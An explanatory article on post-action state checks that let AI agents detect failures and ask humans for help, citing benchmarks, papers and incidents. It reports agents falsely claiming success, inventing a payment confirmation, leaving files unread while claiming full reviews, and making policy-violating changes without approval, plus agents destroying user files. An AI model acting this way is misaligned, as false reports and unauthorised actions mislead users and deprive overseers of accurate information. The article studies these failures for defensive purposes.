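# State checks after an action as triggers for AI agents to ask a human for help

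## What a state check is and how it leads to a question

An AI agent is a language model that acts on the world through tools such as shell commands, web pages and programming interfaces. Ordinary software called the harness runs the tool calls and returns the results as text. When an agent edits a file, books a room or updates a customer record, it can be wrong about what its action did. A state check is a read-only test, run after the action, of whether the file, calendar or database is now as it should be. If the check fails, the agent or the harness can try again, undo the action, stop, or escalate, which means that the work stops or waits and a person decides how it continues.

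Programmers and roboticists have used checks of this kind for more than fifty years, but their use with language models is recent. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and comes from simulators and benchmarks. Few studies measure escalation itself, so advice on when an agent should ask for help rests more on argument than on measured outcomes.

### Response and effect

The environment state is the actual state of the system the agent works on, such as which files exist, what a database row contains, or how a setting is configured. An action's effect is the change it makes to that state. The response is the information the tool returns to the agent about that change. The response usually matches the effect, and agents are often designed on the assumption that it does.

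*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) represents a tool call as (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r is the response, and S and S′ are the states before and after. It calls a tool atomic if r ≡ (S → S′), meaning that the response faithfully reports the change, so the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Many real tools are not atomic. A payment request can time out after the server has taken the money, so the agent receives an error for an action that worked. A compound update can return a success code when only some of its parts were written. An agent that relies on the response alone will pay twice after the timeout and leave the update half done.

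A state check looks at S′ directly. For that it needs a postcondition, a statement about the environment state that must be true if the action succeeded. Mansoor and colleagues treat it as a predicate C(S′) that equals 1 only when all the expected effects are fully and correctly there. For an agent that records an invoice, theirs reads:

C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [row's invoice number = the number in the request] ∧ [row's amount = the amount in the request]

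The second and third clauses matter most, because a row can exist and still hold the wrong amount or no amount. Someone who knows what the action was for has to write such a formula, because it can't be derived from the tool call alone.

The check can come out true, false or unknown. The result is unknown if the read fails or comes too early, because some distributed systems keep returning the old value for a while after a write (eventual consistency).

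A state check also has to actually read the state. *Antigravity bug* (2026), an unverified report by one user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, describes an agent that announced it had finished a job and gave test results and confirmations that the files existed, when nothing had been written to disk. A state check has to be designed so that text resembling its output cannot appear unless a read has taken place.

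### The loop, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent to book Room 4 for Tuesday from ten to eleven. Before acting, the agent or the harness states the postcondition, which is that the calendar should hold exactly one booking for that room and hour, in the right person's name. It may add a frame condition, a requirement that the action leave something else unchanged, such as every other booking on Tuesday. Checking a frame condition means comparing the calendar with a reading taken before the action. Stating the postcondition early also helps because an expectation written after looking at the calendar tends to fit whatever the calendar shows.

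After the agent sends the booking, the harness checks the calendar with a read-only query, which it can safely repeat as often as needed. It compares the result with the postcondition, and the next step depends on whether they match.

If the postcondition is true, the agent continues. If the outcome is unknown, the agent should wait and read again, up to some limit. If it is false, the agent may retry, but only after the read has confirmed that the booking is absent. Mansoor and colleagues build their method around this rule, which they call verify-before-retry. They also attach an idempotency key to each request, a label that lets the server recognise and drop repeats. They compared the method with an agent that simply retried, in 300 simulated runs with injected timeouts, stale reads and partial writes. They report significantly fewer duplicate actions and about the same rate of task success.

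Undoing makes sense when the action had the wrong effect, such as a booking made for Wednesday by mistake, and can be reversed. An undo can fail like any other action, so it needs its own postcondition. Stopping means reporting the failure and leaving things as they are. Asking makes sense when the next step depends on something only the person knows or may decide, such as whether Room 5 would do or whether the agent may displace a colleague's meeting.

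The wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues tested has no branch for asking a human for help. It resolves ambiguous states without showing them to the model and returns only success or failure. Its published algorithm runs the verifier only when the response is ambiguous, so a plain success response ends the loop without a read of the state. This saves reads, but a partial write reported as a success would go unchecked, which is one of the failures the paper sets out to address. To catch such errors, a loop has to read the state after apparent successes as well.

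### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary of state checks comes from program verification. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published "An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming", which used the notation P {Q} R to mean that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, and Q finishes, the postcondition R will then be true. Hoare wanted to prove such statements for every possible run without running the program. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the Eiffel programming language in the 1980s, based a programming method called design by contract on the same two conditions. Programmers state what each routine requires of its caller and what it ensures in return, and Eiffel can evaluate both conditions while the program runs and raise an exception when one is false. A false precondition points to a fault in the caller, and a false postcondition points to a fault in the routine.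 State checks on agents are much closer to Meyer's method than to Hoare's, because each check covers a single run and nobody proves anything about the language model. They are also harder to carry out than Eiffel's checks, because an Eiffel postcondition typically reads values in the program's own memory, whereas an agent's check may have to query somebody else's database over a network.

The loop of acting and then checking the result comes from robot planning. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a planner that described each action by its precondition and the facts it would add or delete, and assumed that everything else stayed the same. PLANEX, a companion program that Fikes, Peter Hart and Nilsson described in 1972, carried out the plans on the robot Shakey and checked whether the actions had their expected effects. For each point in the plan, it stored the facts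 that had to be true for the remaining actions to work. After an action, it looked for the latest point whose facts held and resumed from there, so it could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary. If no point matched, it called for a new plan. Later service robots could also ask people nearby for help. *Automatic Failure Recovery for End-User Programs on Service Mobile Robots* (Hammond, Biswas and Guha, 2019) kept the STRIPS style of description but gave each fact a probability, because the robot could not observe everything it needed to know.

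### One action or the whole task, after the act or before it

Hammond and colleagues describe a robot with no arms that drives to a mail room, asks someone to put two packages in its basket, and delivers them. If the person forgets a package but still presses the button to confirm, the robot may find out only several steps later, at the recipient's door. The postcondition of the pickup, that both packages are in the basket, was already false when the person pressed the button, but the robot relied only on the person's response.

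A check after each action catches an error close to its cause, but every check can pass while the task as a whole goes wrong. For example, an agent that misreads a request may complete each step of a room booking correctly but book the wrong day. A check at the end of the task compares the final state with what the person wanted, whatever steps the agent took, but by then an error may have done permanent damage.

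A report on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows how much the timing of a check can matter. According to *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, the agent renamed a folder of pictures with a script that relied on a feature of one command shell, bash, while the computer was running another, zsh. The part of each name that should have varied came out empty, so every picture got the same new name and overwrote the one before, until only one of about 883 files was left. The user complained that the agent had not compared file counts before and after. A count at the end would have revealed the loss too late to prevent it, but a count after every rename would have come up one short at the second picture, and the agent could have stopped with only one file lost.

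Approval before an action is a different safeguard, because the person sees only the command and has to imagine the outcome, while a state check examines the outcome itself. Users can set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ask permission before certain actions, though Fortune (2026) notes that some coders prefer to let the agent decide more for itself, partly to save time. Approval would have been the better protection for the renamed pictures. The staff reply on the forum recommended a version of it, which was to have the agent print the full list of old and new names, look for duplicates, and only then run the command. But approval does little for a sensible command that fails when it runs. It also interrupts the person even when nothing is wrong, whereas a state check leads to a question only when the state differs from what was expected.

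### The two errors

A check can itself be wrong, in either of two ways.

| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is correct** | Work rightly continues | False alarm: a retry, an undo or a question for nothing |
| **Result is wrong** | Miss: the error goes on into later steps | Error caught: retry, undo, stop or ask |

One formula in the paper by Mansoor and colleagues illustrates both a miss and a false alarm. Their other test task is to create a customer record, set its status to ACTIVE and send exactly one welcome message. The printed postcondition requires that the status equal "activate" and that the activation time not be empty. It has no clause about messages, so it would pass a customer who received two welcome messages, which is a miss. Taken literally, it would also raise a false alarm by rejecting a record correctly set to ACTIVE, because the strings differ. The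 wording is probably a slip in the write-up, and the code behind the experiment may well be right. But such slips are easy to make in any postcondition, and this formula looks reasonable at a glance.

After a miss, nobody learns that the action failed, and the agent continues from a false premise. A false alarm wastes some time if it leads to a question, but it can do damage if it leads to an automatic retry, because the agent repeats an action that had already worked. Extra clauses in a postcondition reduce misses, but each one adds another way for a correct result to fail the check. If a harness treats unknown outcomes as passes, some of them will be misses, and if it treats them as failures, it will raise false alarms.

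### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had lost his files. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the event to 21 July and describes it only as reported. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) recounts what happened, based on the post-mortem Gupta published four days later.

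Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into another folder, "anuraag_xyz project". The agent correctly noted that it could not rename a folder while inside it, and proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there. According to Gupta, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded and began moving files to the nonexistent folder. When Gupta could not find the new folder, he asked the agent to reverse its steps, but it could not find the files either. The agent then wrote that the creation command had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later moves as successful.

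It is still unsettled how the files disappeared. Gupta's explanation is that when the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the last. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* reports that he is not a developer, and he said he worked out this part with the help of AI. Commenters on Hacker News, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces, doubted his explanation. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name. Another wrote that one file should have remained, but the listings showed none. Microsoft's documentation also lists prompting before overwriting as the default, although a commenter pointed out that this default may not apply when a command runs from a script.

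The dispute hardly affects the case for a check. Every one of the moves depended on the destination folder being there, and its existence was the postcondition of the command just before. A single read between the two would have tested it. In PowerShell, the Windows command shell, it is one line:

`Test-Path "..\anuraag_xyz project" -PathType Container`

If the folder was missing, as Gupta concluded, this check returns False, and at that moment every file is still in its original place. But the agent also wrote that its security settings kept it from searching outside the project folder, and the destination was outside it. The same restriction might have blocked the check, and then the agent would not have known whether the folder existed. That uncertainty is also reason enough to hold back a bulk move that may be irreversible.

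Retrying the command would have been a poor choice. One commenter suspected that the folder creation had failed because of the restriction on location, in which case the same command would have failed again. It was up to Gupta whether to put the folder somewhere else or give the agent wider access. The agent could have asked him something like: "I tried to create 'anuraag_xyz project' next to the current folder, but I cannot confirm that it exists. I have not moved any files. Shall I create it inside the current folder instead, or would you rather create it yourself?"

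## Why the agent's own report is not enough

Agents usually end a task by telling the person what they did. State checks are useful because these reports are not always reliable, and an agent that wrongly reports success is unlikely to ask for help. A false success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the environment state shows it is not. Several teams have measured how often this happens by using a program to compare the final records with the correct ones.

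### How often agents claim success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts false successes in two existing collections of runs. The larger one holds 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark covering an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In each run, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records through tools. A program then compares the final state with the state the task required. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

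To find out what the agents told the customer in the failed runs, Advani searched each closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set contains claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been". The second contains admissions of failure, apologies, hand-offs to a human and questions like "shall I proceed". Advani counted a message as a false success if it had phrases from only the first set, as an honest failure if it had phrases from only the second, and as ambiguous if it had phrases from both or neither.

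| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. False successes make up about one in ten of all runs in the airline and retail domains, and 6% of all runs overall. Searching for phrases is crude, but human labels agreed with it in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failed runs. The sample left out the ambiguous messages, some of which may also be false successes.

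The telecom figure is striking, but the evidence behind it is weak. In that domain the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see whether a fix has worked. Advani suggests that this independent check may keep false claims down, in which case the customer serves as a state check. Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis because the figure rests on one domain and 15 false successes, and because telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

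The second collection comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Its agents write a status of "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so Advani did not have to interpret prose. Advani analyzed only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", since the other two wrote "success" every time they finished, and excluded runs that ended without a status. The agents declared success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the remaining 1,879 failed runs. The share was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which were current in 2024, so the 75.8% describes an older generation of models.

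### What the transcript shows and what the records hold

An agent's transcript can mislead people, who often read it to decide whether to trust the agent. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example in which a traveller asks for a quiet room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says that it has added the request. But the booking's special requests field is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in.

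ThinkingBox is a test environment that looks for such gaps. It comes with 507 tasks from five fictional businesses, in retail, travel, car insurance, banking and consulting. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the records, and a simulated user gives out details only when the agent asks for them. After the conversation, a program applies a set of checks, each of which returns 1 or 0, and multiplies the results:

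V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

A run fails if any check fails. For the quiet-room task, the main check compares the whole database with the expected one, so it also catches changes that nobody asked for. A model checks only whether the agent told the traveller that the request depended on availability, because there are many ways to say that.

Microsoft's later post, *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, covers 121,680 attempts by twelve models, with each model running each task 20 times. Of these attempts, 79,853 failed. Without the database, 67.24% of the failures looked finished, because the agent's last message signalled completion and asked nothing, the agent had called at least one tool that changes records, and its last tool response contained no explicit error. The final database differed from the expected one in 98.95% of failures. In 77.61% a field held the wrong value,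 in 43.30% the agent had made a change nobody asked for, and in 25.36% a required change was missing.

The agent's reports may have been truthful in some of those runs. In one task, company policy requires a manager's approval before an agent may move a traveller from a suite to a cheaper room. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller that it was done, which was true. The traveller could not tell from the message that the agent should have left the booking alone, so an honest agent could have misled them in the same way.

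Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the paper behind the benchmark, sort the failed runs by their main visible fault. Their figures for 14 models are close to those in Microsoft's first post, which covered 12:

| Main fault in the run | First post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| A tool error, failed precondition or empty lookup from which the agent did not recover | 77.5% | 79.9% |
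| A successful call that left the wrong state | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| An incomplete or contradictory answer to the user | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| No attempt at the required change | 2.5% | 2.9% |

The large first group includes agents that carried on as if a failed action had worked. These runs often showed some sign of trouble earlier, but the transcript could look clean by the end. Li and colleagues offer the labels as descriptions of what is visible in each run, not as proven causes.

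The 20 repetitions also show why an agent's past successes are a poor reason to skip the check. Microsoft distinguishes between the average success rate, the tasks a model passed at least once, and the tasks it passed every time.

| Model | Average success | Passed at least once | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 401 of 507 | 241 of 507 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 462 of 507 | 128 of 507 |
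| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 476 of 507 | 68 of 507 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 453 of 507 | 38 of 507 |

These counts come from the post, and Li and colleagues give somewhat higher rates of success on all 20 tries for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. In both sets of figures, Kimi-K3 can do almost any of these tasks at least once, but someone who saw it succeed on one attempt would learn little about whether it would succeed on the next. Claude Opus 5 solves fewer tasks but repeats its successes far more often. Even so, it failed more than half of the tasks at least once in 20 tries.

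### How a false report comes about

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI Safety Institutes of Singapore and Korea gave agents routine tasks involving sensitive data. One task was to book a flight on a website and add it to a calendar. The agent filled in the payment page and clicked the Pay button. The tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then said it could see a message saying "Payment has been completed", although no tool output contained such a message.

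A later snapshot still showed the payment form and the Pay button. The agent clicked something else, again skipped the snapshot, and said it could now see the reservation details. It then created two events in a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. The postcondition of the payment step was that the site showed a confirmed reservation. The one snapshot the agent took gave it no reason to think this had happened, so it should have stopped then. By continuing, it also left two wrong entries in the calendar, where anyone who checked would have found apparent confirmation of a booking that nobody had verified.

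An agent can also make a false report without inventing anything. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site. The experimenters had the network return a forged success response. The agent accepted it and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Even an honest agent can make this mistake, because of the gap between response and effect described in the previous section.

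Pressure from the prompt is another cause of false reports. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models claimed success in 22.8% of responses even after seeing clear evidence that the action had failed. Among the first three models tested, prompts that forced a choice between fixed answers produced false claims of success in 85.0% of cases, while neutral and urgent prompts produced almost none. The scenarios also differed between prompts, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. Still, designers of report forms for agents would do well to include "failed" and "unknown" among the options.

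Some false claims are easy to disprove without reading the environment state, because the harness logs every tool call. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested assistants that had no tools, and 8.7% of their responses claimed an action that never happened, such as setting a reminder. When the assistants had a memory tool, 10.4% of responses said a preference had been saved when the assistant had made no call to save it. A harness could catch this by rejecting any claim of a write that has no matching call. This check would not catch the failed payment, because the agent did click the button.

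When an agent claims to have read a file, the log may be the only evidence, because reading usually leaves no useful trace in the environment state. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team asked coding agents to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agents left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose that they had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

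### Asking another model to read the transcript

A common way to monitor agents is to give the transcript to a second language model and ask whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 tau2-bench runs, using five prompts for each judge. Some prompts included a checklist or called for a turn-by-turn review, and others left out the agent's final message or all of its prose.

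The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a judge gives each run a suspicion score s. AUROC is then the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_false > s_real) + ½ P(s_false = s_real)

Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of judge and input, Sonnet 4.5 reading the transcript without the agent's last message, scored 0.640. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, and the best of them scored 0.632. Most of the other scores were between 0.48 and 0.58.

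Advani attributes this to the judges taking confident language as evidence of completion. Three of them rated runs with honest admissions as more likely to have failed than runs with confident claims, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the task was to tell false successes from honest failures, every judge scored between 0.18 and 0.30, well below chance. All of those runs had failed, so the judges were right to give the honest ones a high likelihood of failure but should have done the same for the confident ones. A monitor with this bias would send a person the cases in which the agent had already admitted the problem.

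The same judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, which Advani takes as a second demonstration that they fail. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the AppWorld test contained only failed runs. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and honestly reported "fail" in the other half, so a judge that correctly called every run a failure, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

Advani then trained a simple text classifier on labelled runs. It breaks the text into words and word pairs, weights the rarer ones more heavily, and feeds the result to a set of decision trees. On tau2-bench tasks held out of training, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. The next table shows the recall and precision when the classifier or the best judge flags the most suspicious runs for a person to review. Recall is the share of all false successes that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged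 runs that are false successes.

| Share of runs flagged | Classifier: recall | Classifier: precision | Best judge: recall | Best judge: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The classifier did better than the judge, as the AUROC scores also show, but the difference between 72% and 13% exaggerates its lead. The classifier's figures imply that about 7% of the runs in its pool were false successes, while the judge's figures imply about 45%. In a pool like the judge's, even a perfect monitor that flagged 10% of runs could find only about 22% of the false successes. It is fairer to compare each monitor with flagging 10% of runs at random, which would find 10% of the false successes in either pool. The classifier found about seven times as many as random flagging would, and the judge about 1.3 times as many.

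If 70 of 1,000 runs were false successes and the classifier flagged 100 runs, it would catch about 50 of the false successes and miss about 20. The person who receives the flags would check the other 50 runs for nothing. The classifier reads the transcript but not the environment state, so a flag means only that the transcript resembles others that went wrong. It doesn't show the person that the refund is missing or the date is wrong. The classifier also learns the vocabulary of one business. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail, or the other way round, the AUROC fell to about 0.67. A simpler version recovered most of the loss with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain.

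Some evidence also favours model judges. Baek and colleagues wrote 5 to 15 specific criteria for each task, mostly yes-or-no questions, and had their judge check them against the agent's actual tool calls. They reviewed a tenth of the runs by hand and found that the judge generally caught agents claiming things they had not done. In one run the agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, and the judge flagged that the call to send the email had no attachment. Baek and colleagues give no detection rate for such cases, so their result can't be compared directly with Advani's. But asking whether the email had an attachment is much closer to testing a postcondition than asking whether the agent did its job. Advani's judges were also older models, and newer ones may do better.

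A model that judges an agent's work from screenshots can still be misled if it also reads the agent's own account. *OSReward* (2026), a study of models that judge computer-use agents, includes a run in which the agent was supposed to execute `git status` in a terminal. Neither the command nor any output appeared on the screen, but the judge gave more weight to the agent's account than to this evidence.

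### Stated confidence and measuring before claiming

An agent could also report its confidence as a number, and the harness could ask a person for help whenever that number is low, as some robot systems do. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy, 2026) tested whether such numbers are informative in computer-aided design, where software can measure the result exactly. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7 Max) wrote code for mechanical parts such as flanges, bushings and brackets. For each way of working, every model attempted 13 tasks three times each, for a total of 156 attempts.

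The study counts a silent failure when three things coincide: the part is a valid solid v, the agent claims completion d, and the part fails at least one of its checks:

silent-failure rate = Pr[v ∧ d ∧ ¬pass]

When the agents wrote the code in a single step, they claimed completion in 153 of 156 attempts, but only 64.1% of those claims were correct. Silent failures accounted for 22 attempts (14.1%), and the other wrong claims were about code that produced no valid part. Code that crashes doesn't count as a silent failure, since everyone can see that it has failed.

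In the second arrangement, the harness built each version of the part and returned its measurements, including the size, volume and position of every hole. It gave no targets or verdict, so the agent had to compare the measurements with the specification itself. The harness also rejected any claim of completion until the agent had seen the measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%), and 96.0% of claims were correct. The agents claimed completion in 80.8% of attempts, down from 98%.

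To separate the effect of the measurements from the effect of the rule about claims, the team ran a third arrangement with the same measurements but without the rule. It had 14 silent failures, compared with 5 with the rule, and only 67.6% of claims were correct. The difference in silent failures is only marginally significant, but the difference in correct claims is large. The two sets of runs for Sonnet and Qwen were three months apart, which weakens the comparison. Still, the results suggest that giving an agent access to the state does little if the agent can claim success without checking it.

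Stated confidence was nearly useless in the single-step runs, where the agents gave an average confidence of 0.97 but succeeded 64.1% of the time. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success over groups of attempts with similar confidence, fell from 0.32 in those runs to 0.09 when the agents had to measure first. The chance that confidence would rank a correct part above a wrong one rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Haiku and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek. Sonnet made no errors in the measured runs, so its ranking could not be scored. Qwen reported a confidence of 1.0 whether it was right or wrong, and its ranking fell to chance. A harness that asked for help when confidence fell below a threshold would never have asked about Qwen's parts.

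Some agents claimed success even when their own measurements contradicted it. DeepSeek made a bushing with a bore 15 mm long instead of the required 30 mm. It noted in its reply that the bore was half the required length, but still reported the part as done, with a confidence of 0.60. A low threshold for asking for help would have caught the error, as would a harness that compared the two lengths.

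The study is small, and the specification for one task, an L-shaped bracket, allows two readings of the bracket's depth. This task accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures across all the main arrangements. Without it, the silent failure rates are 11.1% for single-step work and 1.4% with the measurement rule, so the contrast remains.

### Whether better models will report accurately

One objection is that false success may disappear as models improve. Large differences between current models give this some support. In Advani's tau2-bench data, false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the study by Rodrigues and colleagues, the two weaker models were silently wrong in 31% and 37% of the valid parts they claimed in a single step, and the two stronger ones in 8% and 10%. The team had predicted that greater capability would reduce silent failures much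 less than it would improve the ability to produce a valid part, but reports that the data did not support this.

But reasoning ability alone does not seem to be enough. Advani read the reasoning that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, produced in its false successes, and found explanations of why the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Newer and stronger models still make many false claims. The Tara Research Team tested eight proprietary frontier models and four open-weight ones, and even the best of the twelve gave a misleading report in 59% of its incomplete reviews. In the browser study with the forged response, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared the task finished in about 65% of runs on deliberately altered tasks, compared with 99% or more for four other agents. When they declared success, they were wrong 55% and 58% of the time, respectively.

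The broadest recent test is *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026), which ran 16 models on AppWorld tasks. It provides a newer comparison for Advani's 2024 runs. In the unaltered environment, the models passed 69.5% of tasks on average, and 27.4% of runs contained a false claim of success or of a particular action. Lia and Dipta then added four everyday hazards, including a write that returns an error that doesn't show whether the write took effect, and a message in which someone other than the user asks for a change. The pass rate fell to 31.3%, and false claims rose to 61.4% of runs. Even Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate fell from 96.6% to 56.0% with all the hazards present.

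Lia and Dipta's percentages are shares of all runs, while Advani's are shares of failed runs, so the two can't be compared directly. A run that passes its task can also contain a false claim. But in both environments the rate of false claims is close to the rate of failure, which suggests that models in 2026 still report many of their failures as successes. False claims also rose under the hazards, so a model's reports can be much less accurate in use than they were in a clean benchmark test.

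The objection also confuses an agent's willingness to admit a failure with its knowledge of the failure. An accurate report needs both. Training may well improve willingness, but knowledge depends on whether the agent, or something else, has checked the result. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software-engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases when they had only their own reasoning to go on, but they still solved 72% of tasks because failing tests and error messages revealed what they had missed. Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, since they seldom had a comparable way to confirm a repair.

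A better model may check more often, and may stop when it is unsure. *AutoBuddy* (2026) reports signs of this in a simulated workplace where agents find and carry out tasks on their own initiative. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of claiming completion without acting, at 27.5% of the tasks it attempted, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 14.8%. The characteristic failure of the newer GPT-6 models was instead to stop and ask. The study counts this as an error because the agents often asked about requests that only appeared to conflict.

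## Writing down the expected state

A state check can only catch errors that its postcondition rules out, so the errors it catches depend on who writes the postcondition and what they work from. A programmer may write it, or a language model may write it from a policy document or the user's instruction, and each tends to make different mistakes.

### One invoice, four specifications

Suppose an agent has to enter an invoice with number n and amount a in a company's accounts. Let I be the set of invoice rows before the action and I′ the set afterwards. For simplicity, assume that no two suppliers use the same invoice number. Each requirement in this table adds to the one above it.

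| Requirement | Condition | A wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The row exists | I′ contains the row whose ID the tool returned | The amount is empty because only part of the write succeeded |
| It has the right contents | Some row in I′ has number n and amount a | There are two such rows, because the agent retried after a timeout |
| There is exactly one | Exactly one row in I′ has number n, and its amount is a | The agent overwrote a different invoice to create it |
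| Nothing else changed | I′ is I plus that one row, and every other table is as before | The agent misread the amount, and the check took a from the agent's own call |

A check on contents covers only the fields listed in it. A row with the right number and amount passes even if the currency or supplier is wrong, so somebody has to decide which fields matter.

The count also needs careful wording, because a check for exactly one row with number n and amount a can miss an error. If the agent first saved the invoice with a wrong amount and then added a correct row, only the correct row would match, so the check would pass and the faulty row would stay in the accounts. Counting all rows with number n, whatever their amount, would find both rows.

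The last requirement is a frame condition, which states what the action must leave unchanged. It is named after the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A logical description of an action has to cover everything the action doesn't change, and that list is practically endless. STRIPS avoided the problem by assuming that anything not listed as an effect of an action stays the same, but a harness can't safely assume this of a language model. Many of the failed ThinkingBox runs included changes that nobody had asked for, and a check of only the new row would miss them.

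Even the strictest version depends on where n and a come from. If the harness copies them from the agent's tool call, the check shows only that the database did what the agent asked, so an agent that misreads 1,200 as 12,000 will pass. To catch that error, the harness has to take the values from the invoice or the user's message. The frame condition also doesn't cover effects outside the database, such as an email to the supplier.

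A frame condition can also be too strict. If it forbids every other change, it will fail when saving an invoice updates a running total or the time of the last change, or when a colleague enters another invoice in the same minute, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

### Comparing everything before and after

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) show how to write a frame condition without listing everything that must stay the same. They built working replicas of four office services that keep their data in database tables: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project tasks, and Google Calendar. The harness copies every table just before the agent starts and again when it stops, then sorts the rows that differ into three groups. Added rows exist only in the second copy, deleted rows exist only in the first, and updated rows have the same key in both but different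 contents.

Each task comes with a set of assertions A about these differences. An assertion names a group, a table, some conditions on the fields, and the number of rows that should match. The invoice would need one assertion, which is that the invoice table has one added row with number n and amount a. A separate list F names the fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Every other change counts as a side effect:

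clean = 1 if each change is covered by an assertion in A or involves only fields in F, and 0 otherwise

pass = clean × [every assertion in A holds]

In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. Checking this takes two assertions, one about a deleted file and one about an updated file. An agent that did both and also deleted a third file would score zero, even though no assertion mentions the third file. A harmless change, such as a temporary folder the agent forgot to remove, would also bring the score to zero unless the assertions or the ignore list covered it.

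Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models on the benchmark's 224 tasks. Without documentation for the services, the models passed between 29% (Llama 4 Scout) and 76% (DeepSeek v3.2) of them. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect research files in a shared "hub". It called the wrong function, received empty responses and reported success. The run still failed because the comparison checks the tables, which contained no new hub, and not the model's report.

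Two features of the benchmark make this comparison easier than it would be in an office. The harness reads the database behind each service, which the agent cannot see, whereas a harness for the real Slack could read only what Slack's interface returns. Nobody else uses the agent's copy of the services, so the agent must have made every change. In a shared calendar, a colleague's new booking would look like a side effect of the agent's action. A harness there would need a narrower frame condition, such as one covering only changes made under the agent's account.

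### Contracts attached to tools

Programmers can write a postcondition by hand for each tool, as Mansoor and colleagues did for their invoice and customer tasks. A programmer knows what the tool is supposed to do, and can test the postcondition once and reuse it in every task. But programmers can forget a clause, such as the one about welcome messages, and the work grows with the number of tools. The tasks in Agent-Diff use 108 functions from only four services.

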